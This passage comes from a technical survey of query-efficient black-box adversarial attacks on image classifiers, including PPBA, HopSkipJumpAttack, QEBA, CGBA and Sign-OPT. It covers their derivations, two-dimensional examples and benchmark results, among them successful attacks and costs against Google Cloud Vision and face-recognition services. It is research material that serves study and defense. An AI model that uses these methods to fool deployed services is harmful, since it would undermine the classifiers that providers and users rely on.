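Compared with uniform sampling, the tables raised the success rate by 2 to 3 percentage points. Over all images, they reduced the number of queries by 15% on ResNet-50, 17% on VGG-16 and 6% on Inception-V3. Uniform sampling also beat Bandits with its coarse grid on all three networks, so most of PPBA's advantage over that attack did not come from the tables.

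SimBA-DCT fooled slightly more images than PPBA on ResNet-50, but used more queries. The abstract's claim of up to 24% fewer queries matches the comparison with SimBA-DCT on VGG-16, over all images. The saving was 14% on ResNet-50 and 11% on Inception-V3. SimBA-DCT changes only one wave at a time, which makes it easy to tell which wave each answer is about but limits each step to a single wave.

PPBA had a larger lead when the perturbation was limited to an L-infinity norm of 0.05. It fooled ResNet-50 on 96.6% of images, with an average of 427 queries per success, while SimBA-DCT fooled it on 88.4%, with an average of 646. Both attacks did worse on Inception-V3, where PPBA succeeded on 67.9% of images and SimBA-DCT on 64.2%.

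Li and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which then charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries. They used 50 images, an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and steps ten times as large as before. An attack succeeded if it removed the three labels the service originally ranked highest, so they minimised the largest probability it returned for any of the three. PPBA succeeded on 84% of the images, with an average of 314 queries per success, or about 47 cents. The test shows that PPBA worked against a deployed service that returned probabilities, but not that it could work with labels alone.

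Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can see confidence scores, and they list PPBA as score-based in the later AHA paper. *Back in Black*, a survey of black-box attacks by Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), also classifies it as score-based. PPBA's 430 queries are not comparable with AHA's 20,000, because AHA gets less information from each query and has the harder goal of reaching a chosen label.

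Other score-based attacks have since overtaken PPBA. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Square Attack as the best score-based attack that uses no surrogate model. Square Attack adds small blocks of noise at random places and keeps those that help. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 black-box attacks, ranks MCG, which uses a surrogate, first among score-based attacks.

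### Where labels alone break the method

PPBA discards most of the information in the scores, since the attacker calculates the loss but records only whether it fell. A fall means that the new image is closer to being misclassified than the current one, even when both are far from the decision boundary. A label also gives a yes or no, but it can't replace this comparison because it shows only which side of the boundary the new image is on.

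When the model returns only labels, the loss is 1 if it returns the original label and 0 if it returns any other. PPBA starts at the source image, where the loss is 1. Its first step changes a typical pixel value by about 0.0008, or a fifth of one level on the 0 to 255 scale. On average, even the white-box attack in the same subspace produced perturbations more than six times as long as this step. The label will almost certainly stay the same, so PPBA counts the step as ineffective, rejects it and tries again from the source image, however many queries the attacker makes.

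The tables don't help choose the next change either. After 430 such failures, each of the three changes has been tried about 143 times and has a success rate of about 1/145. Scaling these nearly equal rates gives each change a probability of about one third, as at the start. The first effective step would change the label and end the attack, so its success could not guide later steps.

The attacker could instead accept steps that leave the loss unchanged. The walk would then move, but at random, and it would take about 250 steps to reach a norm of 5. This amounts to adding random low-frequency noise and hoping that the label changes.

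Other score-based attacks have the same problem. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) concludes that score-based methods do not work when the attacker sees only the predicted label. A label-only PPBA would need a starting point on the adversarial side of the boundary and a different test for an effective step.

### Two label-only substitutes

To test a step, the attacker could treat z as a direction from the source image and measure the distance along it to the decision boundary, where the label changes. A step is effective if it shortens this distance. Unlike the label, the distance usually responds to small changes in direction, so PPBA's tables would again record useful information.

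The drawback is that measuring the distance takes many queries. Each comparison needs a binary search, which takes ten queries to narrow the distance to about a thousandth of the initial range. At that rate, the 430 comparisons in PPBA's average successful attack on ResNet-50 would take 4,300 queries.

The attacker can avoid most of these searches by testing the new direction once, at the current radius or slightly closer. If the image is still adversarial, the boundary along the new ray is no further away than the tested point, so the step is effective. If not, the attacker rejects the step after one query. The test gives the yes-or-no result required for PPBA's tables. A rejection can occasionally be wrong, because a ray may enter the adversarial region and leave it again before the tested point.

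After an effective step, the attacker knows only an upper limit on the new distance, but can find the actual distance with a binary search. If a fifth of the 430 comparisons were effective and each of those needed ten more queries for the search, the total would be 1,290. The attacker could also skip the search and accept the small reduction already confirmed, which saves queries but may miss a much shorter distance. Both totals exclude the queries needed to find the first adversarial direction, and are based on the assumption that a label-only version would need no more comparisons than the original.

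Recent decision-based attacks use similar tests. *ADBA* (2024) tests two directions at the same radius and picks one if it alone fools the model. If both succeed or both fail, it tries another radius. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses this approach to choose among several starting directions. If some are still tied after a set number of rounds, the attack picks one of them at random.

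Nobody appears to have published a label-only version of PPBA, and the project page for Li and colleagues' code describes only programs for ImageNet and Google Cloud Vision. But several decision-based attacks use parts of the method. *QEBA* can search the same kind of low-frequency subspace. *SurFree* (2020) draws −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability for each low-frequency coefficient, much like PPBA without its tables, then scales each value according to the strength of the corresponding wave in the source image.

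*DeltaBound Attack* (2022) is close to the ray-distance version. It also draws −1, 0 or 1 for each low-frequency coefficient, uses these values to change its current direction, and evaluates the new direction by its distance to the boundary. But it draws uniformly, so it does not learn which changes work for each coefficient. *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) does learn a distribution of perturbations from labels, but over pixels and with reinforcement learning instead of a table of counts.

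### PPBA's tables and AHA's mean

In the AHA paper, Li and colleagues cite PPBA as evidence that past queries can guide new ones. AHA stores that history as one continuous direction, the mean of its random draws, while PPBA stores six counts for each coefficient, or 9,000 counts for ResNet-50. Both methods preserve the sign of a useful change, unlike the variances in the Evolutionary Attack.

PPBA's tables can also record that a coefficient is best left alone. If "up" and "down" each succeed 10% of the time and "stay" succeeds 30%, the next probability of "stay" is 60%. AHA can't learn this because it adds the same amount of fresh noise to every coordinate. PPBA's three probabilities set both a mean and a variance for each coefficient. In the worked example, the mean change is 0.29 steps upwards and the standard deviation is 0.76 steps.

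AHA has a different advantage because its values are continuous. A coordinate that moves four times as far as another gets four times the credit or blame. In PPBA, every coefficient that changes moves by the same amount, so a single step cannot change an important wave more than an unimportant one. Both memories keep a separate entry for each coordinate, so neither can record that two changes work only in combination.

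The two attacks also respond differently to failure. AHA makes the opposite direction more likely, while PPBA lowers the probability of the change it tried and divides the lost probability between the other two options. In the worked example, when "up" fails, the probability of "stay" rises from 0.333 to 0.354 and that of "down" from 0.190 to 0.203.

PPBA never discounts old outcomes, which would matter more in a long label-only attack. AHA's short memory lets it follow a boundary whose orientation changes, but in PPBA each new answer has less effect as the totals grow. After 15,000 queries, each change would have about 5,000 recorded outcomes, and one more would alter its success rate by less than 0.02 percentage points. A label-only version would probably need to reduce the weight of old counts over time, as AHA does with its mean.

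## Estimating the boundary's orientation within a subspace

AHA estimates the boundary's orientation gradually, from queries that also move the current point. An attacker can instead stop at a boundary point and query a batch of small probes around it. Averaging the answers gives an estimate of the boundary normal, which the attacker uses to guide one long move.

### HopSkipJumpAttack

HopSkipJumpAttack, by Chen and colleagues, is the model for most attacks of this kind. Each round t has three steps:

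1. Use binary search along the line to the source image to find a point x that is adversarial but almost on the boundary.
2. Draw B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and submit x + δu_i for each, where δ is a small probe radius. Let s_i be +1 if the probe is adversarial and −1 if it is not.
3. Estimate the normal as v = (1/B) · Σ s_i u_i. Move from x in the direction of v by D/√t, where D is the distance to the source. If the new point is not adversarial, halve the step until it is.

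The next round's binary search then uses this move to shorten the distance to the original image. The batch in round t has 100√t probes, so the first has 100. At that rate, 20,000 queries are enough for about 42 rounds, and the last batch has about 650 probes.

A failed probe is as useful here as a successful one because it is evidence for the opposite direction. The table compares the median L2 norms of HopSkipJumpAttack and the Boundary Attack against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

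| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The targeted white-box Carlini and Wagner attack reached a norm of 0.96. The untargeted black-box attack came close to that after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but its targeted version was still far from it after 25,000. Chen and colleagues suspect that the targeted version can get stuck in a bad local minimum because it starts from an arbitrary photograph of the target class.

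They also prove that the attack converges if the attacker knows the exact gradient and the step in round t is D/t^q, with q between 1/2 and 1. It converges to a point where the line to the source is perpendicular to the boundary, though other such points may be closer to the source. In practice they use q = 1/2, which the theorem excludes, but in a CIFAR-10 test it did better than faster decay, no decay or a constant step.

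### How large the probes should be

A probe must be short enough for the boundary to look flat, but long enough to cross it. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine of the angle between the average estimate, over all possible batches, and the true normal is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

Here L limits how fast the gradient of S changes. The bound stays the same as the image grows if δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d, hence the choice of δ = D/d. The bound covers only the systematic error from curvature, not the random error of a single batch.

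The radius has a lower limit because binary search stops slightly inside the adversarial region. If that offset is much larger than the probes' typical movement along the normal, nearly every probe is adversarial and the answers give little information about the boundary's orientation. With δ = D/d, the typical movement is δ/√d, or D/d^(3/2). Chen and colleagues set the precision of the binary search to the same size, so in the worst case about 84% of probes are adversarial.

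They correct for this imbalance by subtracting the batch's mean answer from every s_i before averaging. Without the correction, a batch with too many successes adds up random directions unrelated to the normal. In their CIFAR-10 test, they varied the radius from 0.01 to 100 times a reference value of 10D/d. The reference value gave the best estimates on average, and the correction helped most at the other radii. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the attack to classifiers with randomized outputs, where a single label near the boundary is unreliable.

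These probes are too small for many real services. At a distance of 40 on a 224 by 224 image, a probe changes a typical pixel value by about 0.0000007, or less than a five-thousandth of one level on the 0 to 255 scale. If the service accepts only whole levels, rounding removes almost all of that change. *QEBA* therefore rounds each image before submitting it and uses the remaining change in the average. This makes the arithmetic correct, but the probes must still be large enough to change the image after rounding.

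### How accurate one batch is

The accuracy of the estimate follows from the flat-boundary calculation for random steps. For probes from a subspace of m dimensions that contains a share c of the normal's length, the component of one probe along the normal is again cz/√m, where z is a standard normal draw. Multiplying the probe by its answer s_i makes this component positive, and the average of |z| is √(2/π). The B probes together therefore contribute

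B · c · √(2/(πm))

along the normal. Because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, the sum of B probes has a length of about √B. Dividing by this length gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the normal:

cosine ≈ c · √(2B/(πm))

For 100 probes in all 150,528 dimensions, c is 1 and the cosine is about 0.02, an angle of almost 89 degrees. In a subspace one sixteenth as large, the cosine is 0.08c. Even an estimate with a cosine of 0.02 is more useful than a single random direction, which has a typical cosine of only 0.0026 and points to the wrong side half the time.

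To double the cosine, the attacker needs four times as many probes, or a subspace with the same c and a quarter as many dimensions. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 in the full space would take at least 59,000 probes. When B is no longer small compared with m, independent probes begin to overlap, and the cosine is closer to c · √(q/(1 + q)), where q = 2B/(πm).

### QEBA's three subspaces

*QEBA*, the subspace version of HopSkipJumpAttack, has three versions. The spatial version draws its probes by bilinear upscaling, the frequency version uses low DCT frequencies, and the third applies principal component analysis to gradients from surrogate models. For the third, Li, Xu and colleagues averaged the gradients of five ImageNet networks on 280,000 images and kept the 9,408 strongest components, to match the size of the other two subspaces.

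They prove that the expected cosine is at most c · √(B/m) times a factor between 2/π and 1. The expected cosine equals this bound for very small probes, and the factor approaches √(2/π) in high dimensions, which gives the formula above. The proof assumes that the probes are exactly perpendicular to each other.

They measured a share c of 0.5 in a subspace one sixteenth of the full size and put the resulting cosine at around 0.06. That exceeds their own upper limit of 0.052, and the formula gives only 0.041. The subspace therefore doubles the accuracy of a batch of 100 rather than tripling it, which means it needs a quarter as many probes to match the accuracy of the full space.

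Li, Xu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet images against a ResNet-18. Each cell gives the share of images that reached an L2 norm of 12.3, then the share that reached 3.9.

| Attack | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 16%; 2% | 50%; 6% | 84%; 28% |
| QEBA, spatial | 40%; 8% | 74%; 32% | 98%; 70% |
| QEBA, frequency | 42%; 6% | 76%; 30% | 96%; 66% |
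| QEBA, principal components | 36%; 4% | 74%; 20% | 98%; 68% |

All three subspaces helped, but their results mostly differ by one or two of the 50 images, so the test does not establish which is best. It does suggest that the surrogate gradients were not worth the effort, since simple interpolation did as well without a surrogate. Li, Xu and colleagues suspect that 280,000 images were too few to find the best components in 150,528 dimensions.

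QEBA and HopSkipJumpAttack were also tested on two online face services, with one pair of images per service. On Face++, HopSkipJumpAttack's images still showed two pairs of eyes after more than 6,000 queries. QEBA's images were closer to the original and had smoother changes.

### Learned projections and the best scale

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, replaced the fixed subspace with a trained image generator. The attack, NonLinear-BA, can use an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder or a generative adversarial network (GAN). If f is the generator and u a short random code, the probe is

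f(δu) − f(0)

The attacker adds this difference to the boundary point and averages the answers as before. The paper gives upper and lower bounds on the cosine for linear and nonlinear projections, and conditions under which each is better. In experiments on four datasets and the Face++ service, each kind of projection did better in some settings.

The generator's nonlinearity can matter only if the probes are fairly large. For very small δ, a smooth generator behaves like a linear map, so all the probes lie in one fixed subspace. Training then affects which subspace that is and which of its directions get the longest probes. If the probes are as small as HopSkipJumpAttack's, a good result for NonLinear-BA would be evidence that learning the subspace helps, more than evidence that curvature does.

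Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, ask how large the subspace should be. They prove that an optimal scale exists, and their attack, PSBA, searches for it. The main version uses a Progressive GAN, a generator that builds images at successively higher resolutions, and chooses the resolution at which to draw probes. They report that this version clearly beat earlier attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, and that the best scale was fairly similar across models and datasets.

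The cosine formula shows why there is an optimal subspace size. A smaller subspace reduces m, which raises the cosine, but it also reduces c, which lowers it. The table below uses the formula for independent probes and takes c from the white-box test by Guo and colleagues, which implies a share of about 0.42 for 588 low-frequency dimensions and 0.63 for 2,352.

| Probes in the batch | 588 dimensions | 2,352 dimensions | All 150,528 dimensions |
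|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

The smallest subspace is best for a batch of 100, but its cosine can never exceed 0.42, so the best scale also depends on the batch size. An attack whose batches grow over time, such as HopSkipJumpAttack, should widen its subspace as they grow.

### One move in two dimensions

Several geometric attacks use an estimate of the boundary's normal to find a boundary point closer to the original image. They differ in where they search for this point, which is easiest to see in a plane.

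In both examples, the source image is at (0, 0) and the current boundary point is 10 away, at (8, 6). The normal at that point is vertical, and we assume for now that the attacker knows it exactly. In the flat example, the boundary is the horizontal line at height 6, with the adversarial region above it. In the curved example, the adversarial region is a disc of radius 3 centred at (8, 9), which has the same boundary point and normal.

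**HopSkipJumpAttack** moves up by its fourth-round step of 5 to (8, 11). It then moves back along the line toward the source and meets the flat boundary at (4.36, 6), 7.42 from the source.

**The Tangent Attack** (2021) draws a circle of radius 5 around the current point and takes the line from the source that is tangent to it. Of all the lines from the source that reach the circle, this one makes the smallest angle with the boundary's normal. It touches the circle at (3.40, 7.96) and crosses the flat boundary at a distance of 6.52 from the source.

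**GeoDA** (2020) starts at the source and follows the estimated normal until it meets the boundary. On the flat boundary, this leads straight to the nearest point, (0, 6).

**CGBA** (2023) searches along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the source to the current point. Any point on the semicircle forms a right angle with the two ends of the diameter. The line from the source to the nearest point of a flat boundary also meets the boundary at a right angle, so that point lies on the semicircle. As Swaminathan and Akgün point out, it is where the semicircle crosses the boundary. Here the semicircle, with centre (4, 3) and radius 5, crosses the boundary at (0, 6).

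**CGBA-H**, the variant for strongly curved boundaries, tests only a few points on the semicircle. It first tries the direction halfway between the current one and the normal, then a quarter of the way, and so on until a point is adversarial. It then runs a binary search from that point straight towards the source.

| Move | Distance, flat boundary | Distance, disc |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 7.42 | 9.22 |
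| Tangent Attack | 6.52 | 9.09 |
| GeoDA | 6.00 | misses the region |
| CGBA | 6.00 | 9.43 |
| CGBA-H | 6.71 | 9.06 |
| Nearest possible point | 6.00 | 9.04 |

On the disc, the Tangent Attack has to halve its radius once. The methods that are perfect on the flat boundary do worst on the disc. GeoDA's ray misses the region, passing to its left. CGBA finds the point where its semicircle crosses the disc's edge, but this is no longer the nearest point.

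### When the estimate is poor

In a real attack, the estimated normal is far from exact, and the error affects the methods differently. On a flat boundary, let κ be the cosine between the estimated and true normals, and cos θ the cosine between the true normal and the line from the source to the current point. GeoDA's ray meets the boundary at a distance from the source proportional to 1/κ, while the current distance is proportional to 1/cos θ, so GeoDA makes progress only if κ is larger than cos θ. In the earlier example, where cos θ is 0.1, a batch with κ = 0.04 would lead to a point 2.5 times as far from the source.

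GeoDA therefore has to use larger batches in later rounds. Its default subspace has about 5,600 dimensions, where even 5,000 independent probes give a cosine of at most 0.6. This makes the final perturbation at least 1.7 times as long as the shortest one.

CGBA's semicircle lies in the plane that contains both the current direction and the estimate. A poor estimate gives a poor plane, but the attacker can still find the best point in it. If cos θ is small, the new distance is approximately

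D / √(1 + κ²/cos²θ)

With cos θ = 0.1, a batch of 100 probes in the full space reduces the distance by 2%. In a subspace with one sixteenth as many dimensions, the reduction is 7% if c is 0.5 and 22% if c is 1. HopSkipJumpAttack could match these reductions in the same plane only if its step were the right length. Its first step is as long as the distance to the source, which for κ = 0.02 would increase the distance on a flat boundary.

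The Tangent Attack also has less room to improve on HopSkipJumpAttack than the two-dimensional example suggests. A rough estimate is nearly perpendicular to the line to the source, so in round t HopSkipJumpAttack turns by an angle whose tangent is 1/√t, and the Tangent Attack by one whose sine is 1/√t. By round 25 these angles are 11.3 and 11.5 degrees.

SurFree skips the estimate and searches a semicircle in a plane that contains the current direction and a random one. This saves the batch of queries, but a random direction usually has only a small component along the normal. On a flat boundary, the formula implies that a batch of B probes is as useful as about 0.64B random directions. A batch of 100 probes, plus about 27 queries for searching, is therefore as useful as about 64 random directions. To match that efficiency, SurFree would need to test each direction with no more than two queries.

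The Triangle Attack (2022) also works without a normal. It draws a triangle in a low-frequency plane, with the source and the current adversarial point as two of its corners, and submits the third corner. If the angle at the source is α and the angle at the current point is β, the law of sines gives the new distance before the attacker makes any query:

D_new = D · sin β / sin(α + β)

In the flat example, α = 53.1° and β = 36.9° give the nearest point, at a distance of 6. The attacker does not know these values, so it adjusts α and β according to which corners are adversarial. This method needs fewer binary searches because the current point never has to return to the boundary.

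CGBA's developers compared all of these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows median L2 norms for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| Tangent Attack | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
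| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |

The results fit the flat-boundary calculations well. The Tangent Attack performs almost identically to HopSkipJumpAttack, GeoDA slows down early, and CGBA beats SurFree at every budget. The Triangle Attack starts nearly as fast as CGBA but then almost stops. HopSkipJumpAttack and the Tangent Attack searched all pixel values while the others searched low-frequency subspaces, so some of CGBA's lead over those two must come from its subspace.

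### Where curvature defeats the flat model

Target classes often occupy narrow regions, which resemble the disc more than the half-plane. In targeted attacks on the same network, CGBA's median norm after 1,000 queries was 78.99, worse than HopSkipJumpAttack's 64.27 and CGBA-H's 56.01. After 20,000 queries, CGBA's median was 5.38, better than HopSkipJumpAttack's 7.99 but still worse than CGBA-H's 4.03. In untargeted attacks on this network, CGBA and CGBA-H stayed within 8% of each other at every budget tested. CGBA's full search of the semicircle is therefore a disadvantage mainly when the region is narrow.

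Khine and colleagues argue that flat approximations such as GeoDA's inevitably fail where the boundary curves sharply, and that CGBA's semicircle meets the boundary whatever its shape. The second claim is true because the semicircle runs from the source to an adversarial point, but the disc example shows that the point where it meets the boundary may not be a good one.

The Two-third Bridge Attack (2025) uses the boundary's curvature rather than assuming the boundary is flat. It mixes the current direction with the estimated normal, weighted by k, and uses binary search to find the k at which the boundary is as far from the source as it is in the current direction. If the boundary dips towards the source between these two directions, some smaller k must give a shorter distance. The attack uses two thirds of the k it found, a fraction its developers chose because it gave a direction close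 to the best one in their experiments.

On the disc, the two equally distant directions are 23 degrees apart. If the weights are k for the normal and 1 − k for the current direction, the two-thirds rule gives a distance of 9.10, close to the minimum of 9.04. Using half the angle would give exactly the minimum here because the disc is symmetrical. The two-thirds rule is empirical and is not guaranteed to work for other shapes.

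### Batches or a remembered direction

If the boundary is flat, cos θ is fixed at 0.1, and each method searches the same subspace with its best step size, a random walk with AHA's memory progresses about 1.9 times as fast per query as one without memory. Estimating the normal from batches of 100 probes progresses about 3 times as fast as the walk without memory, counting the 27 queries each round uses for searching. With fewer than about 30 probes per batch, searching takes up so large a share of the queries that the walk with memory is faster.

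In experiments, the remembered direction does better at first than this suggests. In Swaminathan and Akgün's targeted attacks on ResNet-50, HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance fell only from 92.8 to 88.2 between 100 and 400 queries, while AHA's fell from 80.4 to 71.5. AHA benefits here from a smaller search space and from short steps, which suit a narrow target region. HopSkipJumpAttack uses its first hundred queries on one imprecise estimate and often has to halve the step that follows.

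A comparison with CGBA-H is fairer, since it also searches a subspace and starts with batches of only 30. In its developers' targeted test, the two attacks stayed close for the first 5,000 queries, after which CGBA-H pulled ahead:

| Attack on ResNet-50, targeted | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 64.27 | 34.58 | 17.68 | 7.99 |
| AHA | 56.55 | 23.04 | 11.46 | 8.23 |
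| CGBA-H | 56.01 | 21.83 | 9.47 | 4.03 |

AHA led early in the test by Swaminathan and Akgün, so the early order is uncertain. In both tests, the batch methods were ahead at 20,000 queries. Even HopSkipJumpAttack, which doesn't use a subspace, had caught up with AHA by then.

AHA's fixed random step may explain part of its late slowdown, because the source step has to make up for the sideways movement. On a flat boundary with a 30% success rate, the source step can no longer compensate once √m · cos θ / c exceeds about 204. In AHA's subspace of 9,408 dimensions, with c = 0.3, the walk stalls at cos θ = 0.63, where the nearest boundary point is still 37% closer to the source image than the current point. An attack that estimates the normal has no such limit, because it probes separately from its moves and can increase its batch size as it goes.

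Chen and colleagues note that batches also save computing time. AHA's queries have to run one at a time, because each image depends on the answer to the previous one.

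## Searching for the direction with the nearest boundary

The Boundary Attack and its successors move a point through the adversarial region towards the source image. An attacker can instead search from the source image for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. This approach, called ray search, replaces the yes-or-no result of a single query with the distance to the boundary, which can vary gradually.

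### From labels to distances

Cheng and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 with an attack called OPT. For a direction w, they define g(w) as the smallest λ > 0 at which the image

x_s + λ · w/‖w‖

receives a label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g(w) and submits the image at that distance. If the ray never meets the adversarial region, g(w) is infinite.

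Turning a ray slightly usually moves the point where it meets the boundary only slightly, so g is usually continuous. For a flat boundary at distance R from the source, g(w) = R/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the ray and the boundary normal. Turning the ray from 60 to 59 degrees shortens the distance from 2R to 1.94R, a change the attacker can measure.

The distance can still jump when a ray grazes the adversarial region. For example, if the region is a disc of radius 3 whose centre is 12.04 from the source, the ray through the centre reaches the disc at a distance of 9.04. As the ray turns away from the centre, the distance grows to 11.66, and beyond 14.4 degrees the ray misses the disc. Yuan and colleagues measured in *GuidedRay* that rays often miss in targeted attacks.

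The definition of g does not involve the classifier's gradient, so ray search also works on models without gradients. Cheng and colleagues used it against gradient-boosted decision trees and found imperceptible adversarial changes within 30,000 queries.

### What one distance costs

To measure g for the first time, OPT moves outwards from the source in small steps until the label changes, then runs a binary search within the last step. Later measurements take fewer queries because the new direction is close to an old one with a known distance. OPT tests the old distance along the new direction, moves outwards or inwards by 1% at a time until the label changes, and again runs a binary search within the last step.

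OPT needs precise distances because it estimates the slope of g from small differences. It draws a random direction u and computes

[g(w + δu) − g(w)]/δ · u

with δ = 0.005. It averages this over 20 random directions and moves w the opposite way, choosing the step length by a line search that takes further queries.

The distances must be measured precisely. Suppose the boundary is flat, w and u both have length 1, the image has 150,528 pixel values and cos θ is 0.1. The random change alters g by only about 0.013%. Measuring that difference to within a tenth of its size takes about ten bisections of the 1% interval, plus two queries to find the interval, so the 20 directions need about 240 queries.

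In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, OPT reached a mean L2 norm of 6.98 after 71,100 queries, 4.71 after 127,086 and 3.11 after 237,342. The last two norms are about a fifth lower than the Boundary Attack's at similar query budgets. The white-box Carlini and Wagner attack reached 1.94. OPT's advantage over the Boundary Attack was larger on MNIST, where OPT reached 1.05 after 51,683 queries and the Boundary Attack took 143,357 to reach 1.11.

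Cheng and colleagues also prove a convergence rate, which they describe as the first for a label-only attack. They assume that the gradient of g changes at a limited rate and that the attacker measures g precisely enough. The attack then needs at most on the order of d/δ₀² rounds to bring the average squared slope of g below δ₀². This guarantees a direction where g is nearly level, but not necessarily the best direction. The proof also requires the probe size to shrink in proportion to 1/d, whereas the experiments used 0.005 for every dataset.

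### One query per probe

*Sign-OPT* (2020), by the same lead author, avoids most of the binary searches by recording only whether each random change makes the boundary nearer or further. The attacker measures g(w) once, then submits the image at distance g(w) along w + δu_i for each random direction u_i. The sign s_i is −1 if that image is adversarial and +1 if it is not. The attacker adds up the products s_i · u_i and moves w in the opposite direction.

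This resembles HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate of the boundary normal, but every probe lies at the same distance from the source, so the attacker learns only which way to turn the ray. On a flat boundary, the ray should turn towards the normal.

The gradient estimate loses little accuracy when the attacker discards the size of each change. With B random directions in d dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(B/d) if the attacker measures every slope. If it records only signs, the cosine is √(2B/(πd)), which is 80% as large and the same as for HopSkipJumpAttack's probes. In the example above, OPT uses 240 queries to measure 20 directions and gets a cosine of 0.012, while Sign-OPT can test 240 directions with the same number of queries and get 0.032.

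Whether Sign-OPT beats HopSkipJumpAttack depends on the task. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Sign-OPT's perturbations had a mean L2 norm of 8.79 after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, compared with 11.65 for HopSkipJumpAttack. In targeted attacks on the Swin transformer, Sign-OPT did much worse, with a mean of 19.95 after 20,000 queries, compared with 12.75 for HopSkipJumpAttack.

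### Momentum as memory

Sign-OPT discards each gradient estimate after using it. An estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.03 to the true gradient is mostly noise, but the noise differs from round to round while the useful part stays similar. If the gradient hardly changed, averaging 25 estimates would raise the cosine about fivefold.

Xu and colleagues' ARS-OPT stores earlier estimates in a second direction, h, much as AHA stores earlier random steps in its mean. It adapts accelerated random search, a method for optimising functions without gradients. Each round has four steps:

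1. Combine the current direction with the memory to get a point to look ahead from: y = (1 − k)·w + k·h.
2. Measure g(y) by binary search. Then use one query for each of B perpendicular random directions to get the signs s_i, and combine them into v = (1/√B) · Σ s_i u_i.
3. Measure the slope of g along v and multiply it by v to get an estimated gradient G.
4. Update both directions: w ← y − G/L and h ← h − (a/k)·G/L.

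Here L is an upper limit on how fast the gradient of g changes, and a is the expected squared cosine between v and the true gradient:

a = [1 + (2/π)(B − 1)]/d

G is the part of the gradient that lies along v, so on average it equals a times the true gradient. For d = 150,528 and B = 200, a is 0.00085. Xu and colleagues write the update of h in terms of G/a, which equals the true gradient on average, and their proof depends on this. The weight k falls from round to round, so h's steps grow longer relative to w's.

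They prove that the expected gap to the best distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/T², where T is the number of rounds. Their corresponding bound for Sign-OPT is (ln T)/T. The faster rate applies to an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that g is smooth and convex. Convex means that the value of g halfway between two inputs never exceeds the average of its values at those inputs.

Even a flat boundary violates this assumption. Put the source at (0, 0) and the boundary at height 6. The distance to the boundary is 6 in the direction (0, 1) and 10 in the direction (8, 6). At their midpoint, (4, 3.5), it is 9.11, which is more than the average of 8. This happens because g depends only on the direction of w, not on its length. Close to the best direction, g behaves like a convex function of small sideways changes, so the theorem may describe the end of an attack better than its beginning.

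The guaranteed improvement is also slow. If the free constant in the proof equals L, the bound on the gap falls in proportion to 1/(1 + aT/2)². Reducing the bound to a quarter of its initial value takes 2/a rounds, or about 2,400, which is about 470,000 queries at 200 probes per round. In a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, the same reduction takes about 30,000 queries, still more than the 20,000 that Xu and colleagues allowed. The theorem therefore cannot explain gains within those budgets, although an attack may do better than the theorem guarantees.

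The measured gains are large in some settings and absent in others. The table gives mean L2 norms on 1,000 images. The suffix "-S" marks attacks that draw their random directions from a low-frequency subspace. The attacks in the last three rows use two surrogate models.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 queries | Swin, targeted, 20,000 queries |
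|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |
| Prior-OPT | 3.12 | 4.90 | 17.98 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |
| PARS-OPT-S | 3.45 | 3.85 | 8.33 | 4.80 |

In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT. In targeted attacks on Swin, its final norm was about a third of Sign-OPT's, which had almost stopped falling by 15,000 queries. Xu and colleagues credit the look-ahead step with avoiding local minima. But ARS-OPT also replaces the usual line search with a fixed step rule, and the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Except in the targeted attack on Swin, using the subspace reduced the norm more than switching from Sign-OPT to ARS-OPT did.

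### Adding gradients from surrogate models

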